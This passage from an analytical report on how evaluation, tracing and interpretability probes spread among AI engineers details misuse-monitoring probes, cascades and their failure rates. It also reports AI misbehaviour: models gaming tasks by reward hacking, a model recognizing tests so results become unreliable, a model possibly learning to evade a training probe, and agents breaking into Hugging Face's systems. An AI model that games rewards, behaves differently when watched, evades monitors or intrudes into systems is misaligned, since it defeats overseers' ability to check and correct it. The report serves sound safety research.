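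Changing one thing at a time is quick but can miss faults that arise from a combination. With six components and two versions of each, testing the six changes separately takes six runs, or two hours at 20 minutes a run, while testing every combination takes 64 runs, or about 21 hours. One interviewee blamed poor results on such a combination of six parts. The researchers did not test whether their strategies help, so the advice is plausible but unproven.

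They also argue that vibe checks may always be part of the work, because people can legitimately disagree about what makes a good answer. Nahar and colleagues treat manual checking more as a burden to reduce. Each view may be right about a different step. Somebody has to decide what counts as patronizing, but once they have, they shouldn't need to reread every old answer whenever the prompt changes.

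### Manual checking at Microsoft

Nahar and colleagues studied a company with far more support for evaluation than most of these interviewees had. They interviewed 26 people and then emailed a survey to 12,878. Of the 332 replies, only 182 dealt with language-model features.

In Nahar and colleagues' survey, 76.6% of respondents reported manual effort in testing, and 36.3% agreed that many teams lack proper evaluation mechanisms or evaluate inconsistently. Van der Maden and colleagues cite the survey as showing that teams spend 76.6% of their effort on manual testing and that only 36.3% have proper evaluation mechanisms, but it doesn't show either.

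About 57% of survey respondents had worked with colleagues or experts to define their own measures, 50.6% had used a language model as a grader, and 43.3% had built a checker that accepts a range of answers. Only 29.6% had automated their evaluations to run on a schedule, but almost all of them (28.9% of respondents) found it useful. This suggests that most of the difficulty comes before the first run, when a team needs cases, a grader and somewhere to run them. But people who expected to benefit from scheduled runs were probably the first to try them, and with a response rate below 3%, enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer the survey.

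### Why tracing is more common than evaluation

A team can also record what its product does without grading the results. A trace of the refund mistake would show the customer's question, the retrieved pages and the model's reply. This is often what an engineer needs to find the cause.

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* compares tracing and evaluation among people who build agents, products in which a model uses tools over several steps. LangChain sells software for both. Its survey received 1,340 responses in late 2025 and was open to anyone, so LangChain's customers and others interested in the subject are probably overrepresented.

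| Practice | Share of respondents' organizations |
|---|---|
| Some form of tracing | 89% |
| Detailed tracing of individual steps | 62% |
| Offline evaluation, on a fixed set of cases | 52.4% |
| Online evaluation, on real use | 37.3% |
| No evaluation | 29.5% |

Tracing was more common than offline evaluation (89% versus 52.4%) partly because a basic log of requests might count as tracing, whereas an offline evaluation needs a set of cases. Detailed tracing, which takes closer to the amount of work an evaluation does, was only about 10 percentage points more common than offline evaluation.

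Tracing is still easier to adopt than evaluation, and its benefits come sooner. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes adding it to an agent with only a few lines of code. Engineers can trace an agent without agreeing on what a good answer is, and the trace is useful the first time something breaks. An evaluation takes longer to set up and is most useful the next time someone changes the agent.

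Having real users seems to make both practices more common. Among respondents with agents in production, 94% had some tracing and 44.8% ran online evaluations, while the share with no evaluation fell to 22.8%. Complaints may have prompted some teams to start, much as Rogers's cue-to-action would predict. Teams with evaluations may instead have been more willing to release their products. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

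### What the code shows

Surveys record what people say about their evaluations, and developers in the earlier testing study overestimated how much they tested. Researchers can check such answers against the tests in open-source projects. In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications built with them. They found 15,964 test functions in the frameworks and 110,891 in the applications, and read a sample of several hundred from each.

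Over 70% of the testing effort went into tools and workflows, the parts that behave the same way every time. Less than 5% went into the part where the model plans what to do. About 1% of tests covered prompts. DeepEval, a tool that can use a language model to grade answers, appeared in none of the sampled framework tests and in about four of the 382 application tests (1.1%).

These figures are compatible with LangChain's 52.4% because Hasan and colleagues counted tests, while LangChain counted organizations. A project with 300 ordinary tests and one function that runs a 200-case evaluation would have evaluations in only 0.3% of its tests. The researchers also looked only at Python files whose names began with "test_", so they would have missed an evaluation kept in a separate folder under another name. And they sampled each application in proportion to its number of tests, with ten applications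 having about 70% of the total. The 1.1% is therefore weak evidence of how many projects have an evaluation somewhere.

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) counted projects instead. Of 157 open-source agents, 137 (87.3%) had ordinary tests and 78 (49.7%) had some kind of evaluation, benchmark or attempt to provoke bad behavior. The second figure is close to the one in LangChain's survey, which makes that survey more believable. But a folder of evaluations doesn't show that anyone still runs them, and the projects all had at least 100 GitHub stars, so they were more popular than most.

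Ordinary tests can also catch faults that a team might blame on the model after an evaluation. An agent needs a lot of conventional code, called a harness, to carry out the model's decisions. If the harness misreads a date that the model wrote correctly, the customer gets a wrong answer, and changing the prompt may not help. An engineer can test the harness without calling a model, by giving it a made-up model reply and checking what it does.

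Many projects don't do this thoroughly. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, studied ten popular agents and found that tests ran an average of 44% of the lines that depend on the model's output. When the researchers planted faults in this code, the tests caught about a third of them. Coverage of these lines ranged from 5% in RD-Agent, which automates research and development, to 93% in the coding agent Kimi Code. The average describes few of the agents well, but Kimi Code's result shows that good coverage is possible.

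The same team built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for this code. Its tests detected 43 of 250 past bugs, while the best existing method detected two. In the latest versions of the agents, it found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown. The developers had confirmed 69 when the paper was submitted. These tests fit engineers' existing habits, and a failure points to particular lines of code, so they avoid much of the results-actionability gap. But they can't show whether a correctly processed answer states the right refund policy.

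### Inspect and the cost of a shared collection

A team that writes its own evaluation software has to write code to run the test cases, store the results and display them before it learns anything about its product. Inspect is a free framework that provides these parts ready-made. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a web-based viewer and components that developers can reuse across evaluations among Inspect's features. Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, says on the institute's website that hundreds of users have contributed to the framework.

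A common framework also makes evaluations easier to share. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behavior, had found it "quite painful" to convert its evaluations for partners who used other software. Suppose five organizations each have ten evaluations and their own framework. Running all 50 evaluations at every organization would take 200 conversions, four for each evaluation, but none if all five used Inspect.

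Somebody still has to keep the shared evaluations working. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the first eight months of Inspect Evals, a public collection that by then held more than 70 evaluations. To add new ones, the maintainers organized volunteers into five-week groups, with one project manager for every five to ten engineers. Volunteers wrote a plan, had it reviewed, converted an evaluation from a published paper and checked each other's work.

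Contributors then had to show that the new version gave about the same score as the original, within 5%. Larger differences were fairly common, often because the original researchers hadn't published the exact settings. To limit costs, contributors often ran only 10% to 20% of the questions or stopped at $100. A perfect copy could therefore fail this check by chance. If 5% means five percentage points and a model answers 80% of an 800-question benchmark correctly, a random tenth of the questions will give a score more than five points off roughly one time in five. Someone then has to investigate a difference caused only by sampling. The maintainers also had to repeat manual tests whenever an evaluation changed.

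Volunteers could not support all of this alone. The UK AI Security Institute paid for development and maintenance, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers. Arcadia Impact, which ran the project at the time, wrote in its funding proposal *inspect evals* that the collection had more than 90 evaluations in September 2025. It argued that without the project people would have to use unmaintained research code. The argument is reasonable, but Arcadia Impact made it while asking for funding.

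The project has since restricted code contributions to people approved in advance by the London nonprofit that now maintains it, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*. Anyone else can report a problem and upload the logs. The change limits how much outside code the maintainers have to review, but makes it harder for new volunteers to take part.

Coding agents now help with maintenance. The Inspect Evals documentation includes instructions for using an agent to fix a failing test or check a submission against some of the project's standards. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* still requires a person to review an agent's proposed change before marking it as ready, and asks people to write their own replies to human comments.

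Inspect saves the shop's engineer some programming, but it doesn't reduce the arguments about refunds. Unlike a test of scientific knowledge, which teams can share, a test of the shop's refund policy is useful only to the shop. This may be why one person interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues called standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for their product.

### Evaluations written by coding agents

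An engineer could have a coding agent write the test cases, the grader and the program that runs them. Zhou and colleagues at Amazon's cloud division tested this on 20 agents, including a hotel search tool and a medical document processor. When they simply asked coding assistants to write an evaluation, the resulting program ran successfully only 30% of the time.

Another problem was that the evaluations used more than 12 measures per agent on average, many of them about speed or the amount of text processed instead of whether the agent had done its job. The assistants also planned sensible ways to judge the meaning of an answer, but then wrote code that only counted keywords. In the refund example, the plan might be to check that the answer applies the 30-day limit, while the code just searches for "30".

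The researchers then gave an assistant written procedures, code templates and up-to-date documentation for the tools it needed. They counted a first run as a success only if the program worked and produced meaningful results, which ruled out an evaluation that always gave the same score. The success rate rose from 17.5% to 65%. Three experts compared the evaluations without knowing which method had produced them, and they preferred the new ones 79.5% of the time. Coding assistants have improved since, so an unaided one would probably do better today.

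This could greatly reduce friction. If an agent cuts the 12 hours of setup in the earlier example to two, the team recovers its time at the first change instead of the fourth. But a flawed evaluation that appears to work is more dangerous than one that fails on its first run. An evaluation that counts keywords produces a neat percentage, and a busy engineer may not read the code behind it. As with the agent-written test that required the wrong price, someone has to compare a few grades with their own judgment before relying on the rest.

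Engineers do not always have to specify what to measure. Zhou and colleagues' system did as well as or better than the alternatives in 95% of comparisons when users asked only for "an evaluation", and in 80% when users specified what to measure. The system chose what to measure by analyzing the agent's code and traces, so a team that already has tracing is well placed to add evaluation. But traces show only what the assistant did, so the engineer would still have to supply a requirement such as the shop's 30-day limit if it appeared nowhere in the code or documents.

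### Do quality evaluations lead to safety evaluations?

A team that knows how to write test cases, choose a grader and run an evaluation on every change could use the same skills to test for serious harm. Inspect makes this technically easy because its public collection includes, alongside tests of scientific knowledge, Cybench, which measures hacking ability, and AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful requests. Safety evaluations are also easier to share than a test of one shop's refund policy, since many organizations have reason to check whether a model will help with a cyberattack.

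There appears to be no direct evidence that teams take this step by choice. The studies above describe teams at one moment, and none followed a team after its first quality evaluation.

The closest case comes from Microsoft. One interviewee told Nahar and colleagues that a team had moved its red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a product misbehave, into its offline evaluation software, so that both now use the same code. The team did this because a release generally needs both, the interviewee said. Microsoft requires a Deployment Safety Board to approve any language-model feature before release, and again after a significant change such as a new model. The shared tool made the safety work easier, but the team already had to do it.

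The survey fits this explanation. Safety evaluation was more common among respondents (55.9%) than scheduled automatic evaluation (29.6%), although the second is the one that saves engineers time. The comparison is rough, because a team can do a safety evaluation by hand and needn't repeat it on a schedule. Still, if safety evaluation had grown mainly out of routine quality testing, routine testing would probably be more common.

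Dai and colleagues' counts suggest that few open-source projects have taken this step. Only eight of the 157 agents had visible tests for prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or file to hijack the agent) or similar attacks. Even if all eight were among the 78 agents with evaluations, they would make up only about 10% of that group. The true share could be higher, because a project might keep such tests private so that attackers can't study them.

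A much larger group, 95 projects, had tests related to security or safety in a broader sense. Many of these are ordinary tests of limits on the agent, such as whether it can open a blocked website or reveal a password. At least 16 projects must have had both these tests and some form of evaluation, since 95 + 78 − 157 = 16, but the published totals allow an overlap as large as 78. Dai and colleagues recorded both kinds of test for each project, so their data could give the exact number. To learn which kind came first, researchers could check the dates in each project's change history, then ask the developers whether the earlier tests influenced the later ones.

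## Interpretability: adoption where it is cheaper or finds a fault

An evaluation grades the text a model produces. Engineers who run a model on their own machines can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Researchers have invented many methods for interpreting activations, but engineers outside the field rarely use them. One exception is probes, which several large AI companies now run on live traffic, chiefly because the alternative costs much more.

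### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of steps called layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe takes these lists from one layer, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results for each token and averages them over the whole text:

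score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) / n + k

Here x₁ to xₙ are the activations for the n tokens, w is the list of weights and k is a constant. Suppose each token had only three activations, the weights were (2, −1, 0.5) and k was −1. A token with activations (1.5, 0.5, 1) would give 3 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 3, and a token with (0.5, 1, 0) would give 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. Their average is 1.5, and adding k gives a score of 0.5. A standard formula turns this score into a probability of 62%, and the engineer decides how high the probability must be to raise an alarm.

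To train a probe for harmful requests, an engineer collects texts labelled harmful or harmless and runs them through the model. A program then adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the harmful texts score high and the harmless ones low.

The probe needs little extra computation because the model already computes the activations to answer. If the activations for each token consist of 5,000 numbers, the probe adds about 5,000 multiplications per token. A separate language model that uses 20 billion parameters would need about 20 billion multiplications to process the same token. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues reported in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes on Anthropic's models did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with virtually no extra computation. A classifier that small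 is not very accurate, so the probe could not replace a more capable classifier.

### Cascades

The more accurate alternative is to have a second large language model (LLM) read every request and judge whether it is harmful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) says this could double the cost of the service if the second model is as capable as the first.

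A cascade combines the two. The probe scores every request and uses two thresholds. It lets a request through if the score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Only requests in between go to the large model. If q is the share of requests passed on, then

expected cost per request = c(probe) + q × c(LLM)

Suppose the large model costs $1,000 per million requests and the probe costs a ten-thousandth of that, or 10 cents. If the probe can't decide 8% of requests (q = 0.08) and the large model handles those, a million requests cost $0.10 + 0.08 × $1,000 = $80.10, about a twelfth of what it would cost to send them all to the large model. Nearly all of that is spent on the undecided 8%, so a cheaper probe would save almost nothing, while a more certain one would save much more. To bring the cost down to a fiftieth, or $20, the probe would have to settle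 about 98% of requests.

The formula assumes that the requests the probe passes on to the large model are of average length. The large model costs more to run on longer requests, so a probe that passed on mainly long ones would save less.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with Gemini models prompted to do the same task. The probe they selected for further tests first passes the activations through a small neural network, so it isn't linear, but it still cost over 10,000 times less to run than the large models.

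| Type of error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selected probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags ordinary short requests | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 1.05% |
| Flags harmless questions about security | 14.09% | 6.71% | 6.71% | 11.41% |
| Misses short harmful requests | 8.58% | 16.01% | 8.58% | 13.69% |
| Misses harmful requests in very long inputs | 6.06% | 13.42% | 3.03% | 99.13% |
| Misses harm that emerges over several messages | 13.51% | 20.85% | 26.25% | 63.32% |
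| Weighted error over all tests | 2.04% | 2.21% | 2.64% | 6.18% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed harmful request, because nearly all real requests are harmless. Kramár and colleagues mostly call their best probes comparable to the large models, but in one caption they call the probes better. The results support "comparable", since both large models have a slightly lower weighted error and the uncertainty is wide. The difference on ordinary requests could still matter to a product team, because the selected probe would raise about 7,000 false alarms per million such requests and Flash about 3,000.

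Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower error than using either alone, even when the probe passed only 8% of requests on to Flash. Another setting beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The combination can be more accurate than Flash alone because the two make different mistakes. When the probe is very confident, it seems to be right more often than Flash, and sending those requests to Flash as well made the results worse. The margins of error overlap at most settings, so the gain in accuracy is much less certain than the saving.

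The linear probe's 99% failure rate on long inputs comes from averaging its token scores. Suppose a harmful passage has 100 tokens that each score +5, and every other token scores −1. In a text of 200 tokens, the average is (500 − 100) / 200 = +2, which is clearly suspicious. In a text of 100,000 tokens, it is (500 − 99,900) / 100,000, or about −0.99, which is almost the same as for a harmless text. The test's long inputs averaged over 900,000 tokens, which is extreme, but people do give coding assistants very large amounts of code.

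The selected probe avoids this by averaging over only ten tokens at a time and keeping the highest result. But a longer harmless text has more chances to score high by accident. One probe that kept only the highest single values missed no harmful requests in long inputs, but flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs. Training directly on long texts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive. Kramár and colleagues also had a language model search for better designs. It tried about 2,500 and closed roughly half the gap between a standard probe and the best they thought possible, so finding a good design may soon take less expert time.

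None of the detectors reliably caught deliberately disguised requests. Google nevertheless uses probes in production, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed that decision. Anthropic has also deployed cascades that start with a probe, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a language-model reviewer.

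### Reflection AI's monitor

In November 2026 Reflection AI, which trains a large model called Beam, described a probe meant to work without a second model behind it. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) name three obstacles to the wider use of probes. First, probes on their own have usually been less accurate than language models. Second, it is hard for probes to identify which part of a conversation is harmful, a task called localization. Third, running a probe on every token slows the system down unless someone builds the probe into the software that serves the model.

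Localization matters because a harmful request can get a harmless reply. If a user asks for something dangerous and the model refuses, the alarm should stop so the refusal can reach the user. Most earlier probes were trained on a single label for a whole message or conversation, which doesn't show where the harm begins or ends. Alfano and colleagues had a language model divide conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and label each chunk. They trained the probe on over a million of these labels. The probe also keeps a running summary of the conversation, so its score for a token depends on what came before.

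The probe detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks in the test conversations, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large model reading the text. Alfano and colleagues had set both to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a separate sample. The comparison favors the probe in two ways. The probe was trained for this task, whereas Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow. The test labels also came from the same process as the training labels, so the probe could learn that process's judgments, including any mistaken ones. A language model trained on the same million labels would have been a stronger baseline.

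The language models that monitored text raised fewer false alarms on ordinary work. In 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the probe flagged 18, Kimi K3 flagged one, and another language model flagged none. The methods differed, since the probe scored every token and the language models judged whole sessions. Still, if one session in 1,000 were harmful, most of the probe's alerts would be false, and engineers would face the triage work described for static analysis. The language models also caught more harmful standalone requests than the probe did under a strict limit on false alarms.

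To measure overhead, Alfano and colleagues built the probe into SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, and ran Beam on four GPUs. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced total text output by only 0.6% when it had a fifth GPU to itself, but the extra GPU meant that output per GPU fell by about 20%. When the probe shared the original four GPUs, total output fell by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Sharing is therefore more efficient unless the fifth GPU can do other work, and 4.8% is the better estimate of the output a small team would lose.

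Reflection AI has published instructions for using its probe with SGLang and vLLM, another common serving program. An engineer who already uses either program can add a probe without redesigning the system, but still has to train the probe.

### A duty to monitor, and a choice of tool

Cost explains why these companies chose probes, but not why they monitor misuse at all. An engineer gains almost nothing personally from detecting a stranger's attempt to attack another company. Kramár and colleagues say monitoring is needed because misuse is dangerous, and they cite the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, in which the companies commit to protective measures as their models become more capable. Each company wrote its own framework and can change it, but for its engineers the framework is close to a mandate.

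In the example above, monitoring a million requests cost $1,000 with a large model and about $80 with a cascade. A team free to choose might well do no monitoring, which costs nothing, however cheap the probe. Once monitoring is required, the cascade costs about $920 less per million requests than the large model, so engineers have an ordinary business reason to prefer it.

By making monitoring cheaper, probes may also make companies more willing to commit to it. A company is more likely to promise to check every request, and to keep that promise when money is short, if checking adds 5% to its costs than if it doubles them. This effect is plausible, but no published comparison of company policies appears to have tested it.

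### Faults that matter to the people training the model

A probe can help engineers immediately if it detects something they already want to fix. Invented facts, or hallucinations, are an obvious candidate because they annoy customers whether or not they are dangerous. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, trained Google's Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model with downloadable weights, to hallucinate less. Goodfire reports on its product page that this reduced hallucinations by 58%, at about one-ninetieth the cost of using a language model as a judge, with no loss on standard benchmarks.

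*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) explains what those figures include. As the model writes a long answer, one probe picks out its factual claims and another estimates the chance that each is false. When the second probe flags a claim, the system prompts the model to keep, withdraw or correct it. During training, two more probes score these responses, and the model learns to produce ones that score well.

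The 58% reduction applies only when the first two probes keep running after training and the scoring probes choose the best of the model's 32 attempts at each correction. Of every 100 false claims the original model would have made, training alone prevented 10. Inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote prevented another 35, perhaps because having its own mistakes in the text makes the model more cautious. The corrections themselves resolved a further 13. Anyone who downloaded the trained model and ran it normally, without the probes, would therefore get a 10% reduction.

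The model made about 63 factual claims per answer both before and after training, so it did not achieve this by saying less. Its score fell two percentage points on one general knowledge benchmark and changed little on the others. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 to compute rewards that they estimate would have cost $344,064 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search. The $3,818 does not include using Gemini to label the examples that trained the probes. Gemini also graded the final results, so a kind of falsehood it tends to overlook could have gone unnoticed during both labeling and grading.

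Another risk of training against a probe is that the model might learn to change its activations so that the probe no longer detects false claims. Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running the scoring probes on a copy of the original model that training did not change. The safeguard seems to have worked here, but they acknowledge that longer training might overcome it.

Interpretability may also help find faults in training. Companies train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks, and a badly designed task may reward cheating, for example by leaving the answers where the agent can find them. The agent then learns to cheat, which is called reward hacking. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that three open models did this in 50% to 96% of their attempts at three benchmarks, depending on the model and benchmark. Its definition is broad and seems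 to include recognizing an evaluation or reasoning about hidden tests. Goodfire says its probes detect an internal signal of this behavior and catch cases that a language model reading the agent's reasoning misses.

A training team could use such alerts to find and repair the faulty tasks before paying for more training. The team would get a better model for its money, and a safer one, because the model would have less practice at cheating. Goodfire is still researching how well these remedies work, so the advantage is unproven.

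Accounts from independent users would be better evidence than a vendor's experiments. The closest is an account of Rakuten, a Japanese internet company that uses probes to find personal data in text before sending it to other providers, but it comes from Goodfire's staff, in the podcast notes *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*. It is believable partly because it includes the difficulties. The team couldn't train on real customers' data, so it had to use invented examples and hope the probe would work on real ones, in both English and Japanese.

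Engineers also find serious faults without looking inside the model. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users to an extreme degree. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) defends the field but concedes that, as far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behavior and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the investigators relied mainly on transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) found no mention of interpretability in either of the two main reports.

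### Useful results or understanding

Interpretability researchers disagree about whether they should aim for tools like these. Many had hoped to reverse-engineer a model completely so they could rule out hidden deception. In December 2025 a team at Google DeepMind led by Neel Nanda, who also worked on the Gemini probes, announced that it was giving up that goal to work on problems where it could measure progress.

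One reason was the team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many components in the hope that each has a recognizable meaning. Nanda explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team spent much of 2024 on this method, and learned little while it only measured how accurately the components reproduced the activations but more when it tried to use them. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simple tools such as linear probes worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

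In Nanda's other example, Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become much better at recognizing tests, so the results were no longer reliable. Researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from its activations as it ran, the model seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, and they could measure its behavior again. The method is hardly more complicated than a linear probe.

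The team now picks a long-term goal, such as stopping future models from recognizing when they are being tested, and finds a related task it can measure on current models. Its researchers can still follow their curiosity, but they aim to check after two weeks whether it has led to anything that works.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, make a similar proposal for the whole field. They call work actionable if it produces insights that guide someone towards a goal outside interpretability, such as a safer model or a better diagnosis. They would judge it by how precisely it specifies the action and how well the researchers have tested that action. They would also require a new method to beat ordinary alternatives, such as rewriting the prompt or training the model further. They say that, on one benchmark, these two alternatives often control a model's behavior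 better than interpretability methods do.

This standard resembles how engineers choose a method. An engineer whose chatbot is rude will try a new prompt first because it takes five minutes, so beating other interpretability methods isn't enough to show that a method is worth learning. Orgad and colleagues count commercial improvements as well as safety as valid goals. Potts goes further and recommends that the field diversify away from AI safety, where he still had no convincing success to cite in 2025.

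Critics think the new standard will drive out the work that matters most. The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes two scoreboards, one for understanding a model and the other for improving a chosen measure. Under the new approach, research on activations competes with methods that take less effort, and the lines of research that survive will be those that do best on the measure, even if they explain nothing. The post's author would prefer each project to commit to one scoreboard. David Bau, an interpretability researcher whom Orgad and colleagues cite, defends curiosity-led research, arguing that nobody can yet know which techniques will prove useful.

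Nanda's experience with sparse autoencoders is good evidence that researchers can fool themselves without a practical test. It doesn't answer Bau's objection, because a two-week deadline may also end a project that would have paid off in ten years. The two sides are partly discussing different things. Engineers will adopt methods that perform better on practical tasks. The value of understanding is real, but much like the value of a preventive innovation, it is late, uncertain and shared by everyone, so research aimed at understanding probably needs funding more than users. Orgad and colleagues partly accept this and do not want every project to be useful immediately.

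### Explanations that nobody checks

Wide adoption wouldn't guarantee good use. Older interpretability tools have had many users for years, especially feature attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a model's output. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant, and the tool attributes much of the decision to the applicant's postcode. A lender who concluded that people from that area are worse at repaying loans would be misreading the result, because the tool describes only how the model reached its answer, and the model could be wrong. A different attribution method might not give the postcode a large share.

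In 2020 Kaur and colleagues showed that practitioners could be enthusiastic about such explanations while misunderstanding and misusing them. The problem probably persists. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. About 53% had chosen their method partly because it was easy to use or well documented and 47% because it was popular, while 29% mentioned rigorous research behind it. Nearly a quarter had not checked whether the explanations matched what the model did or had assumed they would.

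Yet 76% said the explanations had helped significantly or moderately. Some of them may be right, because even a rough explanation can suggest where to look for a bug. But 44% also said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, so they had little way to tell a helpful explanation from a merely convincing one. The sample is small, and people who liked explanations may have been more likely to respond. Orgad and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance on a task, and that research is stronger evidence than users' impressions.

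These tools therefore spread because they were easy to try and people saw others using them, as Rogers would expect. An engineer can observe both in a day, but a tool's faithfulness to the model's real computation is hard to observe at all.

Newer tools could make the problem worse. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes another's activations in ordinary sentences. These descriptions are much easier to believe than a bar chart but no easier to check, and *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* quotes Anthropic's warning that they may include things the activations do not contain.

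A probe has the advantage that engineers can test it like any other detector, by running it on labelled examples and counting its mistakes, but this doesn't explain what the probe has detected. The probe Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 6.71% of harmless questions about security but only 0.7% of ordinary requests, which suggests that it responds partly to the subject and not just to harmful intent. They found this because they had collected harmless questions that looked suspicious. If they had tested the probe only on obvious cases, it would have seemed far more reliable than it was.

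### Who can use a probe

For a company that runs its own model and has to monitor it, probes do well on several of Rogers's attributes. Their relative advantage is that they cost much less than monitoring with a second language model, and the company can see the saving on its next bill. They are becoming more compatible with existing systems as people build them into common serving software. They are also easy to try, since an engineer can train a simple one on stored activations without changing the product.

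Complexity is a greater obstacle. The formula for a linear probe is short, but versions that work on long conversations need careful design and a lot of labelled data. Alfano and colleagues' probe was still improving after a million labels. Each new kind of harm needs its own probe, and a different model needs new ones because its activations have different meanings. A light change to the model may not require new probes, as Prasad and colleagues found when their scoring probes still worked on the model they had trained. A second language model has none of these requirements, and an engineer can change what it looks for by editing a paragraph of instructions.

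Observability is low because a probe runs inside the serving system, where neither users nor most colleagues can tell it is there. Engineers at other companies learn about it mainly from papers, but a company may not want to publish how its defenses work.

The largest obstacle is access, because engineers who use a model through an API cannot see its activations. The online shop from the previous section could switch to a model whose weights it can download, but it would then have to run that model, or pay someone to run it, for every customer question just to make probes possible. Few shops would do this when a second model can check the assistant's answers through the same API. Orgad and colleagues find it ironic that concern about the most powerful models motivates much of the research, yet companies keep many of those models closed.

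The shop may depend on probes anyway. If its provider monitors requests with one, the shop has adopted the practice by default. The shop can't see the scores or change the thresholds, and if a false alarm blocks a customer's question, it may not learn why. A provider could make probes useful to the shop by returning some of their results, such as the estimated chance that a claim in the answer is false. The shop could then send doubtful answers to staff without understanding the probe or having access to the model.

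## Where the engineer's benefit and safety part ways

Large AI companies adopted probes because they had already committed to monitoring for misuse and wanted to do it cheaply. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, spread without such a commitment because people preferred the results. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, did much of the early work on RLHF. It is therefore the strongest precedent for a safety technique that spread because it was useful.

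Researchers at OpenAI began working on the method in 2017. They expected simple versions to run into trouble with far more capable systems, but wanted a basic method working before they took on harder problems. For a language model, people first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each answer a score. In the usual formula,

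chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance, and an answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance. The last step adjusts the language model so that it writes higher-scoring answers without changing its original behavior too much.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports what happened when OpenAI applied this to GPT-3. Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters chose the newly trained one 85% of the time. That fell to 71% when the original model's prompt included a few worked examples, so better prompting could supply part of the benefit. But a company could still get answers people preferred from a model less than a hundredth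 of the size, which costs much less to run. In the earlier inequality, b was so large that a company had reason to adopt the method even if it didn't care about safety.

People who work on AI safety disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. Some call it nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and blame it for speeding up a commercial race. Others think the chat format, easy public access and a better underlying model mattered more, and that training on good example conversations would have worked almost as well. If the second group is right, RLHF had a smaller advantage over its alternatives than its reputation suggests, and is a somewhat weaker precedent.

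### The alignment tax

Many safety techniques make a model worse at something customers pay for. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax, or safety tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

tax = score before safety training − score after

where both scores come from the same tests of general ability. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports such scores for two small models, before and after an adjustment meant to make them more helpful, honest and harmless.

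| Test | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after | Qwen2.5 7B before | Qwen2.5 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 57.01 | 54.74 | 82.22 | 65.50 |
| General knowledge | 59.78 | 60.01 | 71.39 | 69.31 |
| Truthfulness | 54.29 | 61.07 | 56.37 | 61.05 |

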